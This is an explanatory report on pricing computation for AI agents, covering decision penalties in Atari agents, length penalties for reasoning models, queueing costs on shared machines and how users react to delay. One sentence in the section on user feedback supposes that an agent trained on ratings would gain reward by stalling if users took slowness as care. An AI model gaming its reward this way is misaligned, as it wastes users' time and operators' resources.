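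This charge is high. Suppose, with invented figures, that DQN earns 320 points in 1,600 decisions, so that c is 0.2. An agent that earned half as many points with an eighth of the decisions would collect 160 and lose 40 to the charge, for a net return of 120. An agent that made 1,600 decisions would have to score 440 to match that. The formula would also make c negative in any game where the trained DQN finished with a negative total, so the agent would be rewarded for every decision. Orenstein and colleagues say that in a real application it would be more natural to base c on an actual trade-off between the agent's goals and the cost of its computation.

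Both agents trained for 40 million decisions in each game, with ten runs per game, and were compared on 46 games. Compute DQN made an average of 3.6 decisions a second, compared with 12 for DQN, and scored higher in 75 per cent of the games. Its largest gain was 487 per cent, in Amidar, and its largest loss was 30 per cent, in Demon Attack. On a scale where 100 per cent is human performance, Compute DQN averaged 233 per cent and DQN averaged 189 per cent. The comparison leaves out three games in which DQN stayed below 10 per cent of the human level, and Compute DQN did better in two of them.

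The decision rate varied from game to game. Orenstein and colleagues' totals of game frames imply an average of about 9 decisions a second over the whole of training in Double Dunk, and fewer than 2 in Freeway. The rate also varied within games. In Pong, the trained agent usually decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often after hitting it back. In Breakout, its rate rose as the ball sped up and fell when the ball was stuck behind the wall of blocks. Neither a fixed frame rate set by an engineer nor a uniform reduction in computing can adjust to the state of play in this way.

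The decision rate also changed during training. In Pong, the agent first learned to play well and only then made fewer decisions. In Breakout, it halved its rate within the first million decisions, before it could play well. Extra decisions earned few points then, and each still incurred the penalty c, so the best policy was to make fewer of them. Once the agent had improved, extra decisions earned more points than the penalty took away, and the rate went up again.

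### Why the scores rose

A charge for computation should lower the decision rate, as it did here, but the higher scores are harder to explain. The charge gives an agent no reason to score more points, and DQN can make any sequence of moves that Compute DQN can, because it can choose the same action again. The improvement must therefore come from how the agents learned.

One possible cause is extra experience. Both agents made the same number of decisions, but Compute DQN let more of the game go by between them, so it saw about 660 million frames per game on average, while DQN saw 200 million. Orenstein and colleagues reply that the games in which Compute DQN saved the most decisions weren't the ones in which its score improved most. That is evidence against a simple link between frames and score, but the extra frames could still have helped in all the games.

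Repeating actions may also help an agent learn. Earlier research cited by Orenstein and colleagues found that repetition can lead an agent to explore more widely and make it easier to work out which action earned a reward. The update rule also contributes, since a single update passes information back across as many as eight steps.

In one of two control experiments, DQN had to hold every action for 15 frames, so it made four decisions a second and could not choose when to make them. Compute DQN still scored higher in 61 per cent of 44 games, and averaged 225 per cent of human performance against the slower DQN's 202 per cent. If the slower DQN also made 40 million decisions, it saw 600 million frames of each game, so this experiment also controls for most of the extra experience. A lower decision rate alone therefore seems to account for some of the improvement, and the freedom to vary the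 rate for a further part.

The other control used Rainbow, a stronger agent that adds several improvements to DQN, including updates that span more than one step. Compute Rainbow beat ordinary Rainbow in 57 per cent of games, so multi-step updates can't fully explain the advantage of the Compute agents. But Compute Rainbow's advantage was smaller than Compute DQN's over DQN, even though it cut decisions about sixfold, to just over two a second. As agents get better at learning, the effect on scores may shrink even if they still make far fewer decisions.

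The comparison with DQN combines two changes, because the agent can repeat an action for longer and is also charged for each decision. Isolating the effect of the charge would require scores for an agent that can repeat actions for longer but is not charged. Orenstein and colleagues give no such scores, though they remark that a charge of zero appears only to burden the agent with more values to estimate.

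Their final experiment varied the charge c in Pong, Breakout and Asterix, multiplying and dividing it by 5 and by 10. The decision rate fell steadily as the charge rose, and approached 12 decisions a second as the charge neared zero. The savings therefore come from the charge and not just from the ability to skip decisions. The score hardly changed at any charge in Pong, but high charges lowered it in Breakout and Asterix.

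### A charge for planning

An Atari agent that rarely makes decisions is still playing the game, but an agent that is penalized for planning can stop planning altogether, and then it may never learn how useful planning is.

Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* (2025) modifies Thinker, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves before each real move. Thinker always searches for a fixed number of steps. Wang added an action that ends the search at any point and subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each search step. The task was to pack the most valuable selection from nine items into a knapsack that holds 20 pounds. An optimal packing earned a total reward of 1, and two harder versions added a bonus of 1 or 2 for reaching it. Wang tried penalties from 0 to 0.008 per step and did not derive them from any real cost.

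Wang compared this program with the best of six versions of Thinker that searched for between 3 and 19 steps. With the bonus of 1, the results after subtracting the charge included these:

| Price per step | Steps, free to stop | Reward, free to stop | Steps, best fixed search | Reward, best fixed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 1.938 | 13 | 1.933 |
| 0.002 | 6.9 | 1.899 | 13 | 1.839 |
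| 0.004 | 7.3 | 1.767 | 13 | 1.745 |
| 0.008 | 3.8 | 1.212 | 9 | 1.600 |

Across the three tasks, the program that could stop early did better at 18 of the 23 combinations of task and charge. At the highest charge, 0.008, it did much worse in both tasks where Wang tried it. The scores in the table already subtract the charge, so the savings on computation don't make up for the shortfall. Training had led the program to compute less than was best for its own reward. It searched for fewer than four steps and earned 1.212, when it could have searched for nine every time and earned about 1.6.

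Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, had similar trouble with a language model that plays Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements to unlock. Before each move, the model can write a new plan or keep the old one. The objective adds up the game's rewards and subtracts an amount for every token of a new plan. In early experiments, the researchers penalised invalid moves, very long responses and overly frequent planning. The agents often stopped planning entirely, so the researchers removed these penalties.

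Too much planning can hurt an agent's results even when computation carries no penalty. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and no extra training scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used 38,836 tokens, compared with 11,511 for planning every four steps. In a separate test where an agent had to find its way through a network of points, the model that planned at every step also turned back most often, apparently because too much planning made it keep changing plans. In cases like this, a reward for results alone already discourages some computation.

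A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, did best. It learned from 1,024 example games that included plans, and then from reinforcement learning with no charge for planning. The reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.343 to 0.387 and reduced its token use from 1,870 to 1,714. Its plans became shorter and less frequent as it improved, although learning agents usually don't limit their computation this way. The likely reason is that unnecessary plans were hurting its score.

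Paglieri and colleagues then tested the effect of the charge alone, setting it at 0, 0.001 and 0.005 per token of plan. Higher charges made the plans shorter and less frequent but left the score almost unchanged. They suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down much of its planning, because training has built that planning into the network. This conjecture fits the rest of their results, in which written plans helped most while the agent was still learning.

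A charge therefore seems riskiest early in training, when an agent is not yet skilled enough to benefit from more computation. The Breakout agent recovered from its early drop, perhaps because it could never make fewer than 1.5 decisions a second, a minimum that a planning agent doesn't have. Orenstein and colleagues suggest changing the charge gradually during training, which would let a designer raise it once the agent has learned to use computation well.

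### A charge for each token of reasoning

Language models can also reason in text before they answer a question, and each token of reasoning takes computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, reward a chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more likely, and charge it by length:

reward = log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question) − γ × (number of tokens)

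Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, with and without the reasoning, and γ is the penalty per token. The formula adapts the value of computation to a whole chain of reasoning. If the model can already answer the question, reasoning can add almost nothing, and each token still adds a penalty.

They set γ to 0.1, to bring the benefit and the cost to a similar scale, and report that small changes to it made little difference. Taken literally, this is a very high penalty per token. On a question with four possible answers, reasoning that takes the model from a blind guess to certainty gains log 4, or about 1.39, which the penalty cancels after about 14 tokens. The models' chains were mostly several times longer than that. They survived because training compared chains with each other and did not require the benefit of each to exceed its penalty. For each question,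 the model wrote four chains, and training kept those that scored above the average of the four. The penalty could therefore favour a short chain over a long one without ruling out both.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared their method with STaR, an established method that keeps any chain of reasoning that leads to the right answer, whatever its length. With the charge for computation, the smaller model's accuracy was 50.1 per cent, against 47.4 per cent with STaR, and it wrote 23 per cent fewer tokens. The larger model's accuracy was 63.5 per cent, against 61.9 per cent with STaR, and it wrote 32 per cent fewer tokens. The margins of error overlap, so the safest reading is that accuracy stayed about the same. The two methods also measure the benefit of reasoning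 differently, which may have contributed to the results.

To find out whether the models saved more on easy questions, they called a question easy if the model could answer it correctly without reasoning. The average lengths, in tokens, were:

| Model and questions | STaR | With a charge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, easy | 128 | 72 | 44% |
| 3 billion parameters, hard | 195 | 145 | 26% |
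| 8 billion parameters, easy | 130 | 89 | 31% |
| 8 billion parameters, hard | 202 | 139 | 31% |

The smaller model shortened its answers by a larger share on easy questions than on hard ones. The larger model shortened both by the same share, so it learned to write less in general but became no better at distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Both still matched length to difficulty better than Meta's instruction-tuned versions of these models, which wrote almost exactly as much for easy questions as for hard ones.

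The models also answered questions from MMLU-CF, a broad knowledge test that was not part of their training. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.5 per cent with a saving of 36 per cent, and the larger model's fell from 40.2 to 36.4 per cent with a saving of 28 per cent. De Sabbata and colleagues describe the performance as similar, and the margins of error overlap, but the larger model's drop of almost four points is the clearest sign in their results that a charge might reduce accuracy on unfamiliar material. The smaller model shortened its reasoning least in subjects that need several steps, such as physics and engineering, and most in subjects that rely on recalling facts.

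### Should hard questions get a lower price?

Developers now train many models to reason at length, and they commonly shorten this reasoning with a length penalty, a term in the objective that penalizes each token. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the simplest version, by Arora and Zanette (2025). The model attempts each problem several times, and shorter correct attempts receive higher rewards. De Sabbata and colleagues credit this method with shortening the reasoning of large models in mathematics.

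Later studies have focused on problem difficulty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty per token is too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. A correct solution to a hard problem usually needs a long chain of reasoning, so the penalty can outweigh the reward for a correct answer, and the model learns to cut its reasoning short. A penalty low enough to avoid this does little to discourage padding on easy problems.

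The usual remedy is to vary the length penalty with the model's solve rate, the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates the solve rate from several attempts and penalizes each token more when the rate is high. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) combines this adjustment with a maximum length. If the maximum were 10,000 tokens and the buffer below it 4,000, an answer of up to 6,000 tokens would incur no penalty, one of 8,000 would incur half the penalty and one of 10,000 all of it. For correct answers, the penalty shrinks as the solve rate falls. This works more like a compute budget with a gradual cutoff than like a per-token penalty, since a model gains nothing by shortening an answer from 5,000 tokens to 500.

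*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes further and rewards longer answers on hard problems. If the solve rate is below a threshold, longer answers earn a bonus up to a certain length, and the bonus is larger for harder problems. Above the threshold, longer answers are penalized. The bonus is meant to let the model explore more approaches to problems it can't yet solve.

A token uses about the same hardware and energy whether the question is easy or hard, so none of these varying prices represents its actual cost. Lowering the price for a question has the same effect as raising the value of its answer. If R is the reward for an answer, L its length and λ the usual price, then charging a fraction w of that price means maximising R − wλL. Dividing by w gives R/w − λL, which the same behaviour maximises. Charging a tenth of the usual price is therefore equivalent to treating the answer as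 ten times as valuable. A designer may have good reasons to value hard answers more, but could give them a larger reward directly. With a single price, the agent would then use more computation on hard questions wherever the gain in reward justified it.

The solve rate is also a poor guide to where computation helps, because it is lowest on problems the model cannot solve at all, where extra tokens may achieve nothing. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tested this by rewarding a model for short reasoning and comparing it with the original model on four groups of questions, sorted by how often the original had answered them correctly. Reasoning became shorter in all four groups. Accuracy on the hardest questions mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, since the original model was already failing on them. Accuracy improved on questions the original had answered correctly between 25 and 50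 per cent of the time. The paper's explanation is that the model could often reach the right answer but then lost it through unnecessary further steps.

These results suggest that a plain length penalty hurts performance on hard problems less than *Think Dense, Not Long* predicts. But they don't rule out the reason *Balancing the Reasoning Load* gives for rewarding length. Long attempts at an unsolved problem may usually fail and still help training, because an occasional success gives the model something to learn from. A penalty could remove those successes without lowering the accuracy of a model that was already failing. The loss would show only in comparison with a model that had been free to reason at length throughout training. In *To Think or Not to Think*, accuracy on partly solvable questions was also highest at a moderate length, so increasing the penalty would eventually reduce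 accuracy.

The survey of concise reasoning also describes a method by Su and Cardie (2025) that adjusts the length penalty during training as the model's accuracy changes. This can help a designer find how much the reasoning can be shortened before accuracy falls. The designer still has to decide whether one more correct answer is worth a thousand more tokens.

### Charging for money and time

Most of these experiments count tokens, decisions or steps of search, which are easy to measure and don't depend on the hardware. Orenstein and colleagues counted decisions rather than seconds or watt-hours for that reason. But two runs with the same count can differ widely in computation or time. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and a thousand tokens take longer to produce one after another than in ten parallel streams.

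An agent that can call several models has to take such differences into account. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a language model to solve problems by delegating parts of them to other models and tools. Its reward can include penalties for money spent and time elapsed. To compare free models with commercial ones, it converts the tokens of both into dollars at the rates outside companies charge. This brings the cost term much closer to an operator's bill, though market rates also include the seller's profit and leave out any pollution that nobody pays for.

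*MemPilot* (2026), a system that manages the memory of language-model agents, also charges for dollars and time, but it calculates the time instead of measuring it. It adds a fixed time for each model call to an amount for every token the model reads and writes, and it counts parallel calls as one stage. Measured times vary with the network and with how busy the servers are, which would make the reward noisy and penalise the agent for delays it did not cause. Calculating the time avoids both problems, but it leaves out part of what the user experiences and the delays that the agent's own requests cause other people on a busy server.

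None of these experiments includes energy in the reward, and none measures the value of a second of waiting by observing someone who has to wait. In Crafter, the game pauses until the agent moves, so Paglieri and colleagues treat the penalty for delay as zero. *ToolOrchestra* comes closest to including the user. Its reward weights accuracy, money and time separately according to the user's preferences, so the weight on money can be zero for a user who cares only about accuracy. If that user pays a flat subscription, the operator still pays for the computation, but the reward no longer encourages the agent to use less of it.

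## Under what conditions would users' reactions to delay be enough?

Suppose an agent's reward has no term for computational cost and consists only of the reactions of a user who values good answers and dislikes waiting. A simple model predicts how much the agent would compute. In this model, an answer produced by n steps of computation is worth a·ln n to the user, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of computation adds about 0.69a. The agent takes s steps per second, each second of waiting reduces the answer's value to the user by w, and each step has a resource cost of k.

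An answer of n steps takes n/s seconds, so the user's net benefit is a·ln n − (w/s)n. One more step adds about a/n to the answer's worth and costs the user w/s in waiting. An agent trained perfectly on the user's reactions stops when the two are equal:

n_user = a·s/w

If the objective also includes the resource cost, each step costs w/s + k, and the best stopping point is earlier:

n_best = a / (w/s + k)

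Dividing one by the other gives the overuse of computation:

n_user / n_best = 1 + k·s/w

Here k·s is the cost of running the machine for a second, and w is the cost of keeping the user waiting for a second. Only their ratio matters, and the value of the answers, a, cancels out.

With invented prices, the formula gives very different results for different kinds of work:

| Situation | Waiting, per hour | Machines, per hour | Computation, as a multiple of the best amount | Loss, as a share of a |
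|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person waits for one machine | $30 | $0.10 | 1.003 | under 0.001% |
| A person waits for 64 parallel copies | $30 | $6.40 | 1.21 | 2% |
| A background task on one machine | $0.05 | $0.10 | 3 | 90% |

The last column shows the net benefit lost by using too much computation, which is a(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the multiple in the column before it. The amount a is a natural unit for the loss because it is also the full cost, in waiting and machine time, of an answer of the best length. Using 21 per cent too much computation wastes little, because steps just past the best stopping point add almost as much as they cost, but using three times the best amount wastes nearly a.

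These multiples assume that an answer's worth grows with the logarithm of the computation. Whatever the curve, an agent trained on users' reactions behaves as if a step cost w/s when it really costs w/s + k, but the effect of that error depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If an answer's worth grew with the square root of the computation, the multiples would be squared, to 1.47 for the 64 copies and 9 for the background task. If an answer improved in a single jump and never again, the agent would stop right after the jump under either price. In the earlier example of an assistant, where waiting cost 3 cents a second and the machine 2, the logarithmic formula would predict 1.67 times the best amount, but the assistant reasoned for three seconds instead of two, or 1.5 times, because its gains halved every second.

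### An agent that chooses how many copies to run

In the table, the number of copies was fixed at 64. If the agent can choose the number, the user's wait no longer limits its computation. Let m copies run for t seconds and suppose that they divide the work perfectly, so the answer is worth a·ln(m·s·t). For any t, adding copies improves the answer without making the user wait longer, so the agent does best to run as many as it can.

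Perfect division of labour is a generous assumption, so suppose that m copies achieve only √m times as much as one. The best choice is then to run w/(k·s) copies for a/(2w) seconds, which splits a equally between waiting and machines. If waiting costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $0.10 an hour, that is 300 copies. Heavy parallel computing can therefore be the right choice when a person is waiting. But an agent trained on the user's reactions would keep adding copies beyond 300 and run for a/w seconds, twice as long as it should, because its reward ignores the cost of running the machines each second.

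An operator who relies on user feedback therefore still needs a compute budget for parallel work, such as a maximum number of copies.

### What has to be true

Users' reactions to delay can replace a cost term if all of the following hold:

- More computation makes the user wait longer.
- The user notices the extra wait and minds it.
- The user's reaction reaches the reward at full strength, and training credits it to the computation that caused the delay.
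- The user does not mistake a slow answer for a careful one.
- Running the machine costs little compared with the user's time, or the user pays for it.
- Nobody else bears a cost.

In the model, if only a fraction β of the delay cost reaches the reward, the agent stops at a·s/(βw) steps and the overuse becomes (1 + k·s/w)/β. If users notice only half of their waiting, β is 0.5 and the agent computes at least twice as much as it should, even if the machine costs nothing. If users don't react at all, the agent has no reason to stop while the answer is still improving. If they take slowness as a sign of care and rate slow answers higher, β is negative and the agent gets more reward by stalling.

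These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary, because errors can cancel. In the background task, an irritable user who punished delay three times as harshly as it deserved would lead the agent to exactly the right amount of computation. But the agent would compute the wrong amount as soon as hardware prices or users' moods changed.

Charging the user for machine time helps only if the price matches the machine's cost and affects the user's reaction. Suppose the operator of the background task charges $0.30 an hour for a machine that costs $0.10. The user's total cost is then $0.35 an hour, while the true total is $0.15, and the agent computes only 43 per cent of the best amount. Under a flat subscription, the price of an extra second is zero, and the agent computes three times the best amount, as before. Harm to other people works like an unbilled resource cost. If each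 step also does damage worth e to them, k + e replaces k in the formula.

### When users share a machine

In the discussion so far, each user has had a machine to themselves. *Pricing Computer Services* (Mendelson, 1985) analyses how users delay one another when they share a machine, as in the computing centres of companies and universities.

In the standard model of a queue, requests of varying size arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second, and a single machine can complete μ a second. A request spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) seconds in the system, including its own processing. With 8 requests a second and capacity for 10, that is 0.5 seconds. The average number of requests in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by this time, or λ/(μ − λ), which is 4 in this example.

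The derivative of that number with respect to λ gives the total waiting that one further request causes:

μ/(μ − λ)² = 10/4 = 2.5 seconds

The sender of the request waits 0.5 seconds of this delay and other users together wait the remaining 2 seconds, so the sender feels a fifth of it. In this model, the sender's share always equals the fraction of time the machine is idle, so at 9 requests a second it would be only a tenth.

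Mendelson calls the sender's own wait the "self-regulating" part of the delay cost and the rest the "externality". He shows that delays drive away too few users, in answer to the argument that they make a price for congestion unnecessary. Suppose the number of requests is inversely proportional to what each one costs its sender in waiting and fees, and that without fees it settles at 8 a second. The best rate is then about 6.1 a second. A fee equal to the cost of 0.4 seconds of waiting would achieve this and cut the average wait from 0.5 to 0.26 seconds.

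As evidence, Mendelson cites figures comparing Dartmouth College, which gave its members free access to its computer, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dartmouth's machine did about 30 per cent more processing, but its users spent over three times as many hours at their terminals. Mendelson infers that the average delay was about 2.5 times as long at Dartmouth. His inference assumes the two systems were otherwise alike, and hours at a terminal include time spent typing and thinking, so the comparison only illustrates his point.

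An agent that decides how long to reason adds to the load by making requests longer, and its user may then feel an even smaller share of the total delay. Suppose the load is still 8 requests a second and the machine handles requests in order of arrival. An extra hundredth of a second of processing delays the request's own user by that amount, and does the same to everyone who joins behind the request before the queue next empties, about 20 people on average. The user therefore feels 1/21 of the total delay. If the machine instead divides its time equally among all the requests present, the extra processing slows its own user more, and the user's share is again a fifth.

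Users' combined feedback could reflect the delays they cause each other, depending on how training uses it. If training compares two versions of an agent, each serving its own users on its own machines, the version that reasons too long will have a longer queue and lower average ratings. But if training credits each rating to the request that produced it, a long answer earns a good rating from its own user, and the users who waited behind it give lower ratings to their own answers, even if those were short.

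Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, found the same conflict among customers who can see a queue before they join it. Each customer gains a fixed reward from being served and loses a fixed amount per minute of waiting. Suppose the reward is worth ten average service times of waiting. Customers who consider only their own wait will join until ten people are in the system. If customers arrive as fast as the server can handle them, the limit that maximizes their total net gain is four, and Naor's formulas imply that with the selfish limit of ten they lose about a third of that gain. When arrivals are only a fifth as frequent, the best limit is eight. The selfish limit stays at ten because it doesn't depend on how many people are likely to come later, which Naor considered reason enough to seriously doubt it.

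A toll can correct the customers' choices. In the busy case, the toll should equal the value of between five and six service times of waiting. A toll collector maximising revenue would charge eight and reduce the limit to two. Naor proves that a revenue-maximising toll is never lower than the best toll and is often higher, so a price set by a seller may not make users face the true cost. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* extends the analysis to more general patterns of arrival and finds that, there too, customers who follow their own interest do not generally serve the common interest.

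### Delay and the cost of capacity

An operator can shorten the queue by buying more machines, so the delay that users experience depends on a purchasing decision as well as on the agent. Let v be the cost of one user waiting for a second, and let b be the cost per second of enough capacity to handle one more request a second. The operator's total cost per second, counting the users' waiting, is:

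v·λ/(μ − λ) + b·μ

The best capacity is where one more unit costs as much as the waiting it saves:

b = v·λ/(μ − λ)², so μ = λ + √(v·λ/b)

The right-hand side of the first equation is also the waiting that one further request imposes on other users. At the best capacity, this delay therefore costs as much as the capacity needed to prevent it. With 8 requests a second, for example, a capacity of 10 is best if b equals the cost of 2 seconds of waiting. If one more request arrives each second, the operator can leave capacity alone, and other users will wait 2 more seconds in total, or it can add one unit of capacity, which costs the same and leaves their waits unchanged.

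This equality fails if the operator has chosen capacity badly. With capacity for 20 requests a second, a further request delays other users by less than 0.06 seconds in total, although the capacity to serve it still costs the same as 2 seconds of waiting. With capacity for only 9, the total delay is 8 seconds. Delay is then a poor guide to the long-run cost of computation, but it can still be the right guide to the short-run cost, since running an idle machine the operator already owns costs little beyond electricity. But if an agent learns to reason at length because the machines are idle, the operator will need more machines once demand grows.

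The sender doesn't feel the whole cost under good management, either. At the best capacity of 10, the sender's own wait is 0.5 seconds out of a total cost equivalent to 2.5 seconds. *Pricing Computer Services Under Alternative Control Structures* finds that users' expected delay costs never exceed the cost of capacity in equilibrium, because operators substitute cheap machines for users' valuable time. In the example, the machine costs the equivalent of 20 seconds of waiting every second, while users' waiting amounts to 4 seconds. An operator with cheap hardware can nearly eliminate delay, but the cost of computation is then in the hardware bill, which users' reactions to delay cannot reflect.

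The same paper finds that charging users the cost of additional capacity is often the best policy, provided users have no private information that the operator needs. In the example, users would pay the equivalent of 2 seconds of waiting for each request, which would bring in 16 of the 20. Mendelson shows that, under his assumptions, the shortfall, here 4, always equals the total cost of the users' waiting. A computing centre that had to recover its full costs would have to charge more than this, and its machines would be underused. He also shows that low utilisation isn't necessarily wasteful. When users' time is valuable, it may be best for a machine to be busy only about 38 per cent of the time.

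### When the environment returns the cost

Feedback comes closest to being enough when the person who judges the agent also bears all its costs. Someone who runs an assistant on their own laptop pays for the machine and its electricity, and competes with nobody for its time. If reasoning draws an extra 30 watts and electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs 0.9 cents an hour. If waiting costs the owner $30 an hour, the overuse is 0.03 per cent even if the owner ignores the electricity bill. If the task runs overnight and waiting costs 5 cents an hour, the overuse rises to 18 per cent.

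A limited battery can make computation reduce a robot's reward without any user feedback. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that can use its charge to power its computer or its motors. If its objective is how much it gets done on one charge, energy used for planning leaves less for driving, so the objective needs no separate term for computation. However, each training run must last long enough for energy use to matter, because if every run ends with the battery half full, wasted energy has no effect on the reward.

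*Balancing Actuation and Computing Energy in Motion Planning* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2020) considers robots such as insect-sized flyers and chip-sized satellites, for which planning a path can use as much energy as following it. Its planner keeps improving the path until it estimates that further computing would use more energy than a better path could save.

Budd and colleagues trained an agent to make a similar decision in simulated treasure hunts and car races. After each interval of planning, it chose whether to keep planning or carry out the plan it had. Each interval carried a penalty, which varied at random between problems and was given to the agent as an input. In the treasure hunts, when the penalty was higher, the agent stopped earlier and switched the planner to settings that find a rough plan quickly. A version without information about the problem, including the penalty,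 did worse. The experimenters set the penalty by hand, so the results show that an agent can adapt to a given penalty, but they don't show that a battery would provide the right one.

Saving energy on the computer can also waste it elsewhere. *Energy-Aware Open-Vocabulary Detection Scheduling for Low-Power Robotic Autonomy* reports a 2026 experiment on a small robot that searched for bottles and cups. Running its image recognition less often lowered the computer's average power, but did not always lower the energy the computer used over the whole search, because slower or less reliable vision could make the robot travel for longer. An objective that penalized only the computer's power would miss this effect, but one that counted all the energy used on a mission would include it.

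A robot's battery life also stops reflecting the energy used for computation if the computation happens elsewhere. *Offload or Overload* (2026) examines a mobile robot with a 216 watt-hour battery, whose sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. The battery would last six hours with a 6-watt computer that only passes data to a remote server, but 2.4 hours with a 60-watt onboard computer. The server also uses energy, but none of it comes from the robot's battery.

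In other tasks, the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) posed this problem to language models, using games that don't wait for the player. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on two such games, Frogger and Snake, and rewarded it only for succeeding at the game. The game advanced each time the model had written a set number of tokens, so a car could hit the frog while the model was still reasoning.

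The models were tested on a version of Frogger that none had practised. When the game advanced every 50 tokens, the model trained on a real-time game won 69 per cent of the time. A model trained on games that waited for it won none. It never made a bad move, but it was always still reasoning when a car arrived. A third model, which had to act as soon as it reached its token limit, won 24 per cent, and all its losses came from bad moves. The first model therefore learned when to stop reasoning from the real-time game, without a penalty for tokens or a fixed limit on reasoning.

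The game had to start slowly in training, advancing once every 1,600 tokens, and then speed up gradually. On the versions of Snake used in training, at one move every 100 tokens, this schedule raised the score from 0.57 to 0.90. As with explicit penalties for computation, strong pressure to think less seems most harmful before the agent has learned to think well.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, obtained a similar result with a program that searches through possible moves. While it searches, a fast network keeps making moves. A second small network chooses whether to search for one, two, three or four frames, and learns this choice from the game's rewards alone. In a real-time version of Tetris, the program scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best fixed length of search. In Pac-Man, it scored 2,370 against 2,149, reacting immediately when a ghost was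 close and planning for longer when the ghosts were far away.

These games penalize delay but not the use of computation. In Muppidi and colleagues' Tetris and Pac-Man, the program performs 32 simulations per frame on average whether it searches for one frame or four. It learns how long to search before moving, but it has no way to use less computation, so its energy use hardly changes. In their board games, however, each simulation uses up some of the player's clock. The clock therefore limits computation over the whole game, and the program searches less when that limit is low. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* also proposes a system that reacts and plans in parallel, where the second stream of reasoning uses computation without taking any of the player's time.

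In the overuse formula, a changing environment replaces the impatient user as the source of w, the loss from a second's delay. It may give a more accurate value of w than ratings do, but it still doesn't supply k·s. *Computational Delays*, a much older analysis from management science, treats the loss from delay separately from the cost of the decision procedure. In a changing environment, delay makes decisions obsolete, and the resulting loss measures how good a procedure is. If a faster procedure costs more, the designer has to weigh that cost against the reduction in loss.

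### Charging only for what the feedback misses

A designer who finds that feedback leaves out some costs can add a cost term for them. If that term also includes the user's waiting time, the objective counts the wait twice. Mendelson's fee avoids this. He starts with the full delay a request causes and subtracts the sender's own wait "to avoid double charging", so the sender pays only for the delay to others.

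Charging the full cost on top of feedback counts part of the cost twice, which does the most damage where feedback already works well. With 64 copies and a waiting user, the full cost is $36.40 an hour and feedback supplies $30 of it, so the right charge is $6.40. If the designer charges the full $36.40, the agent behaves as if each hour cost $66.40 and computes only 55 per cent of the best amount. The loss is 15 per cent of a, over seven times the loss with no charge. For the background task, feedback supplies only $0.05 of the $0.15 cost. If the designer charges the full $0.15, the agent computes 75 per cent of the best amount and the loss is 4 per cent of a, compared with 90 per cent of a with no charge.

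On a shared machine, a designer can also count the same cost twice by charging both for the delay to other users and for the capacity that would prevent it. When capacity is at its best level, these are two ways of measuring the same cost. Energy that the machine uses only while computing is a separate cost, which the designer should add unless the price of capacity already includes it.

The charge must also be in the same unit as the feedback. Suppose users rate answers in stars, each second of delay lowers the rating by 0.01 stars, and waiting costs $30 an hour, or 0.83 cents a second. The 64 machines cost 0.18 cents a second, so the charge should be about 0.002 stars a second if the ratings reflect the full cost of waiting. If users notice only half of that cost, 0.01 stars represents a loss of only 0.42 cents, and the charge for the machines should be twice as high. The designer would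 also have to add the half of the delay cost that users miss.

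## How do people react when an AI system makes them wait?

People don't always lower their rating by the same amount for each second of delay, as the example with star ratings assumed. They sometimes rate a slower answer higher, and a wait that doesn't affect their opinion of an answer can still make them stop asking questions.

### Early thresholds and lost searches

Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, estimated how quickly a computer should respond to 17 kinds of request. A key press needed a visible or audible response within 0.1 seconds and a routine request within two seconds, while loading the programs and data for a session could take up to a minute. He based the two-second limit on conversation and short-term memory. Someone halfway through a problem has to hold a lot in mind, and starts to lose it after waiting a couple of seconds. They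 will tolerate a longer delay just after completing a step, such as finding a telephone number. Miller thought sustained problem solving would be impossible with a computer that always took ten seconds to respond.

He called these figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on practised users doing real work. He also deliberately ignored what faster responses would cost, so a designer can't tell from his two-second limit whether a two-second response is worth paying for.

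Miller expected users' efficiency to fall in steps as waits grow longer. Once people have turned their attention to something else, a ten-second wait may be no better for them than a one-minute wait. If so, an extra second of delay does a lot of harm near a threshold but little well past it, and there is little reason to speed up a response after the user's attention has shifted.

Search engines later tested much shorter delays on their own users. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments in which Google's server paused before or while sending results to one group of people and responded normally to another. A pause of 100 milliseconds reduced daily searches per person by 0.20 per cent over four weeks. Over six weeks, a pause of 200 milliseconds reduced them by 0.29 per cent, and one of 400 milliseconds by 0.59 per cent.

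The effect grew with time. People given the 400-millisecond delay searched 0.44 per cent less than the others in the first three weeks and 0.74 per cent less in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, they still searched 0.21 per cent less. According to research reviewed in Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, people notice delays in web search above roughly one second. Many of Google's users may therefore have changed their habits without noticing the wait.

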